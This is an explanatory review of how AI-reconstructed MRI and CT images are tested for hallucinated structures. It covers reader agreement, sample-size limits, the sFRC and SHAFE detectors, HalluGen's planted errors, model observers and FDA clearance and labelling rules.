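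Readers also disagree with one another, so their judgements are an imperfect standard. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, agreement among the six radiologists, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 at fourfold acceleration and 0.39 at eightfold. It reached 0.78 only in the track with unfamiliar scanners. The organisers found that radiologists agreed more when the programs' SSIM scores were further apart. A low correlation between a score and readers' rankings could therefore mean that the score is poor, or that the images are too similar for readers to rank consistently.

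Researchers who knew about hallucinations were not more likely to use readers. Of 80 studies of generative models, 31 mentioned hallucination or unstable output, the highest share among the four largest groups of methods, but only nine used readers. Of 17 studies of self-supervised networks, which learn without fully sampled reference scans, eight mentioned the problem and none used readers.

The reviewers think one reason is that researchers have access to different data. Engineers can use public collections of raw k-space data, while hospital researchers have patients with acute disease but usually no raw data. The studies named 11 public datasets, and none was assembled for acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. The fastMRI+ labels cover 30 kinds of brain abnormality, but no kind of bleeding. A program could therefore rank first on all of these benchmarks before anyone had tested whether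 its images still show a fresh stroke.

### How many clean cases are enough

Even a test with a perfect reference can miss a rare error. Suppose a program adds a false lesion to a fraction *p* of scans. The chance that *n* independent scans are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that *n* clean scans leave open at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

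The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean scans, the upper limit is 0.99%, so they can't rule out a rate of nearly 1 in 100. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean scans.

This calculation assumes that the investigators catch every false lesion. If they notice only half, the limit for 300 scans doubles to about 2%. The limit for erased lesions depends on how many real lesions the scans contain. If 30 of the 300 patients have one small lesion each and the program preserves all 30, it could still erase almost 10% of such lesions in the long run. Neighbouring slices aren't independent, so 300 slices from ten patients provide much less assurance than scans of 300 patients.

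The reviewers describe a comparison of this size by Lang and colleagues. Two neuroradiologists read a two-minute and a ten-minute brain examination of 66 patients and agreed on the main diagnosis in 65. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, so the network may not have been responsible. One discrepancy in 66 is 1.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 7%.

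### Comparing patches by spatial frequency

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* introduces a test that avoids whole-image averages. Its developers, all FDA scientists, divide the output and a reference image into matching patches. A Fourier transform separates each patch into wave patterns, which they group into rings from coarse to fine. For each ring they calculate the Fourier ring correlation:

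FRC = Σ(*F*₁*F*₂\*) / √(Σ|*F*₁|² × Σ|*F*₂|²)

*F*₁ and *F*₂ are the coefficients of the patterns in the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums cover one ring. Suppose a ring has two patterns, with coefficients 3 and 4 in the reference. An output with coefficients 3 and 4 has a correlation of 1, and an output with coefficients 4 and −3 has a correlation of 0.

The correlation usually falls from the coarse rings to the fine ones. sFRC flags a patch if the correlation drops below a set level (0.5 for CT) at a ring coarser than a chosen cutoff. The developers chose the cutoff using patches in which they had already identified false structures. They concentrated on the middle rings because coarse patterns nearly always match and the finest are mostly noise.

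They tested the method on 188 CT images, shrunk by a factor of four and enlarged again with bicubic enlargement, SRGAN or SR-WGAN, a newer network of the same kind:

| Method | PSNR, smooth images | Patches flagged, smooth | PSNR, sharp images | Patches flagged, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | 33.85 | 36.8% | 32.86 | 39.0% |
| SRGAN | 36.74 | 3.7% | 33.72 | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN | 39.93 | 4.2% | 36.05 | 7.5% |

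SRGAN was trained on smooth images, and sFRC flagged more of its patches when the input was sharp, as expected with unfamiliar data. SR-WGAN had a higher PSNR than SRGAN but slightly more flagged patches, some of which may be false alarms. In one flagged patch, SRGAN made fat as dark as air. This error could mislead radiologists, who look for even small amounts of air in the wrong place.

The bicubic results show that sFRC flags lost detail as well as hallucinations. Bicubic enlargement adds almost no false detail, but sFRC flagged over a third of its patches because they had lost real detail. In a test on four brain MRI images at threefold acceleration, it also flagged 31% of patches from a plain Fourier transform and 22% from a U-Net. A flagged patch may therefore contain invented detail, be distorted or just be blurred, and someone has to look at it to find out. A medical officer who reviewed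 the flagged MRI patches with the developers found something wrong in nearly all of them.

sFRC also misses some errors. On single CT slices, it passed several false structures that it flagged only in neighbouring slices. The division in the formula cancels overall strength, so a patch in which all the detail is equally faint could pass too. Another weakness is that the CT images used to choose the cutoff came from the same patient as the test images, so the results say little about other patients. Because sFRC needs a reference image, it can't run on a new patient's scan unless the hospital also takes a full one.

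### Planting false structures to test detectors

Developers need labelled examples to test a hallucination detector, but experts often disagree about which patches are false. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by making the hallucinations themselves. Their method, HalluGen, uses a diffusion model that restores a degraded brain scan in steps. Each step normally corrects the image to bring it closer to the measured data. To create an intrinsic hallucination, HalluGen reverses this correction in a chosen patch, moving the patch away from the data. To create an extrinsic one, it keeps the correction but pushes the patch away from the true image. In both cases, the diffusion model keeps the result looking like a brain.

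HalluGen produced three versions of each of 1,450 brain images: one with no planted error, one with intrinsic hallucinations and one with extrinsic ones. Two experts tried to tell HalluGen's images from ordinary reconstructions and were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet inside the altered patches, the overlap between the tissue shown and the real tissue fell from 0.86 to about 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match.

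Kim and colleagues used the images to develop a score called SHAFE, which compares the output with the true image patch by patch and gives the worst patches the most weight:

SHAFE = Σ*w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *e*^(*δ*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σ*e*^(*δ*ⱼ/*τ*)

*δ*ᵢ is the difference between the two versions of patch *i*, measured with a neural network's features, and *τ* controls how heavily SHAFE weights the worst patches. Suppose 99 patches differ by 0.1 and one differs by 0.9. The plain average is 0.11, close to the 0.1 of an image with no bad patch. With *τ* set to 0.1, SHAFE is 0.87.

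The best version of SHAFE scored 0.79 at detecting hallucinations in 300 real, hand-labelled outputs from three super-resolution networks. PSNR scored 0.58 and LPIPS 0.42, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Like sFRC, SHAFE needs the true image.

Kim and colleagues also trained a detector that needs only the output and the degraded scan, so it could in principle check new patients' scans. It scored 0.91 for planted intrinsic hallucinations, 0.77 for extrinsic ones and 0.73 for the real outputs. A detector with a score near 0.73 might catch two thirds of the bad scans while flagging a third of the good ones. If 10 scans in 1,000 contained a false structure, it would flag about seven of them along with 330 good scans, and radiologists would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

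Extrinsic hallucinations agree with the measurement, so the detector has to rely on other clues, such as unusual anatomy. HalluGen also has trouble adding convincing errors to uniform tissue, so its images provide few good examples there for training detectors. It can't yet produce a specific kind of error on request, such as a false tumour.

Hospitals may also lack the data for such checks. The brain MRI reviewers point out that commercial scanners export finished images but typically not the raw k-space data. Without those data, a hospital or an independent laboratory can't even test whether an image agrees with what the scanner measured.

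### Programs that stand in for readers

A model observer is a program that performs a reader's task, such as deciding whether a lesion is present. It makes task-based assessment much easier because it can examine thousands of images. Developers have used model observers for decades in other kinds of imaging, but the brain MRI reviewers found none in their 263 studies. They hadn't included the term in their search, so they may have missed some.

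In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a test of fine detail at the FDA. The task was to decide whether a small bright mark in a brain image was one short line or two separate dots. They inserted the marks into artificial brain images, simulated the scans, and reconstructed them with a conventional method and with a U-Net. Because they had placed each mark, they knew every correct answer.

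The U-Net did much better on the usual scores, raising PSNR from 28.39 to 33.94 decibels at 4.9-fold acceleration and from 26.64 to 33.54 at 16.4-fold. But for marks 4 mm long, the model observer's score was about 25% lower with the U-Net images than with full scans at 4.9-fold, and about 40% lower at 16.4-fold. A perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so a 40% drop leaves at most about 0.6. In one 16.4-fold example, the U-Net turned a line into what looked like two dots.

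The U-Net did help at 4.9-fold acceleration, where the model observer performed better on the shortest marks with U-Net images than with conventional ones. At 16.4-fold, the observer performed about equally well with both methods for most mark lengths, even though their PSNR differed by almost 7 decibels.

Yu and colleagues checked the model observer against four trained readers, none of them physicians, who compared 640 pairs of images. The model observer's share of correct answers stayed within 0.1 of the readers', the margin set beforehand. But that margin is wide. At 16.4-fold acceleration, the readers were right 89% of the time with the conventional images and 96% with the U-Net's, while the model observer scored 95% and 96%. Its scores therefore did not reflect most of the benefit that the U-Net gave human readers. The readers also saw only marks of 5 to 8 mm, so nobody has confirmed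 that people would do as badly as the model observer at 4 mm, where it found the largest losses.

Programs that already diagnose disease can serve a similar purpose, as in the prostate MRI study by van Lohuizen and colleagues. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) combines reconstruction networks with programs that classify disease or outline structures. Diagnostic accuracy and image scores followed different trends, and some reconstructions could shift the diagnostic programs' bias between demographic groups, which an average over all patients would not show.

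A model observer interprets an image, as a radiologist would, and developers can score its interpretation only when they know the correct answer. Doctors therefore can't use it to establish whether a mark on a new patient's scan is real.

### What the FDA asks manufacturers to show

More than 80 FDA-cleared devices use AI for image reconstruction, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*. Delfino and colleagues write that most radiological imaging devices belong to the FDA's middle risk class and reach the market through a process called 510(k), in which the agency decides whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally.

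The manufacturer states what the device is for and supplies evidence for that use. Because the stated use is often very general, laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality are usually enough, without evidence about specific tasks. The FDA also asks for sample clinical images in its guidance for several types of scanner.

Delfino and colleagues give three reasons for this approach. It keeps requirements consistent for products of the same type. Doctors use images for so many purposes that requiring a clinical study of each would conflict with the FDA's policy of choosing the least burdensome route. And measured scores can sometimes replace clinical tests. A manufacturer that wants to claim a specific use can submit evidence for it. After a device goes on sale, manufacturers must recall faulty products, and the FDA can order extra surveillance if a failure could cause serious harm.

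The burden of testing is a strong argument against testing every use, but it doesn't rule out testing one or two difficult ones. A manufacturer could be asked to show how well readers find small, faint lesions at the fastest setting or lowest dose it offers. Model observers could reduce the burden once researchers have validated them more closely against radiologists.

The case for measured scores is weaker for neural networks. The sFRC paper notes that the standard laboratory measures of sharpness and noise were designed for linear systems, in which the image of two objects together is the sum of their separate images. Technicians usually take these measurements on test objects containing disks, wires or bars. A neural network isn't linear, so it may reproduce a wire perfectly and still invent a fold of bowel. Delfino and colleagues themselves call for better computed measures that could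 substitute for clinical tasks.

### Telling readers that AI made the image

Delfino and colleagues consider it essential for anyone interpreting an image to know whether AI reconstructed or enhanced it. Current guidance only partly addresses this. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft, is not binding. It encourages manufacturers to provide clear labelling that explains what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it, according to *FDA releases draft guidance on AI enabled medical devices*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

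A radiologist who receives a scan from another hospital may never see the labelling in the scanner's manual. A notice attached to each image would reach that radiologist, but it couldn't show which details were false.

The American College of Radiology, the main professional society for American radiologists, asked the FDA in its comments on the draft to consider new forms of oversight for AI reconstruction because the technology may affect image quality and diagnosis. The college's own proposed guidance, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends telling users when an AI tool has run and produced a result, but excludes AI used to acquire or reconstruct images. A radiologist would therefore learn that a program had searched a scan for nodules, but not necessarily that a neural network had produced the scan.
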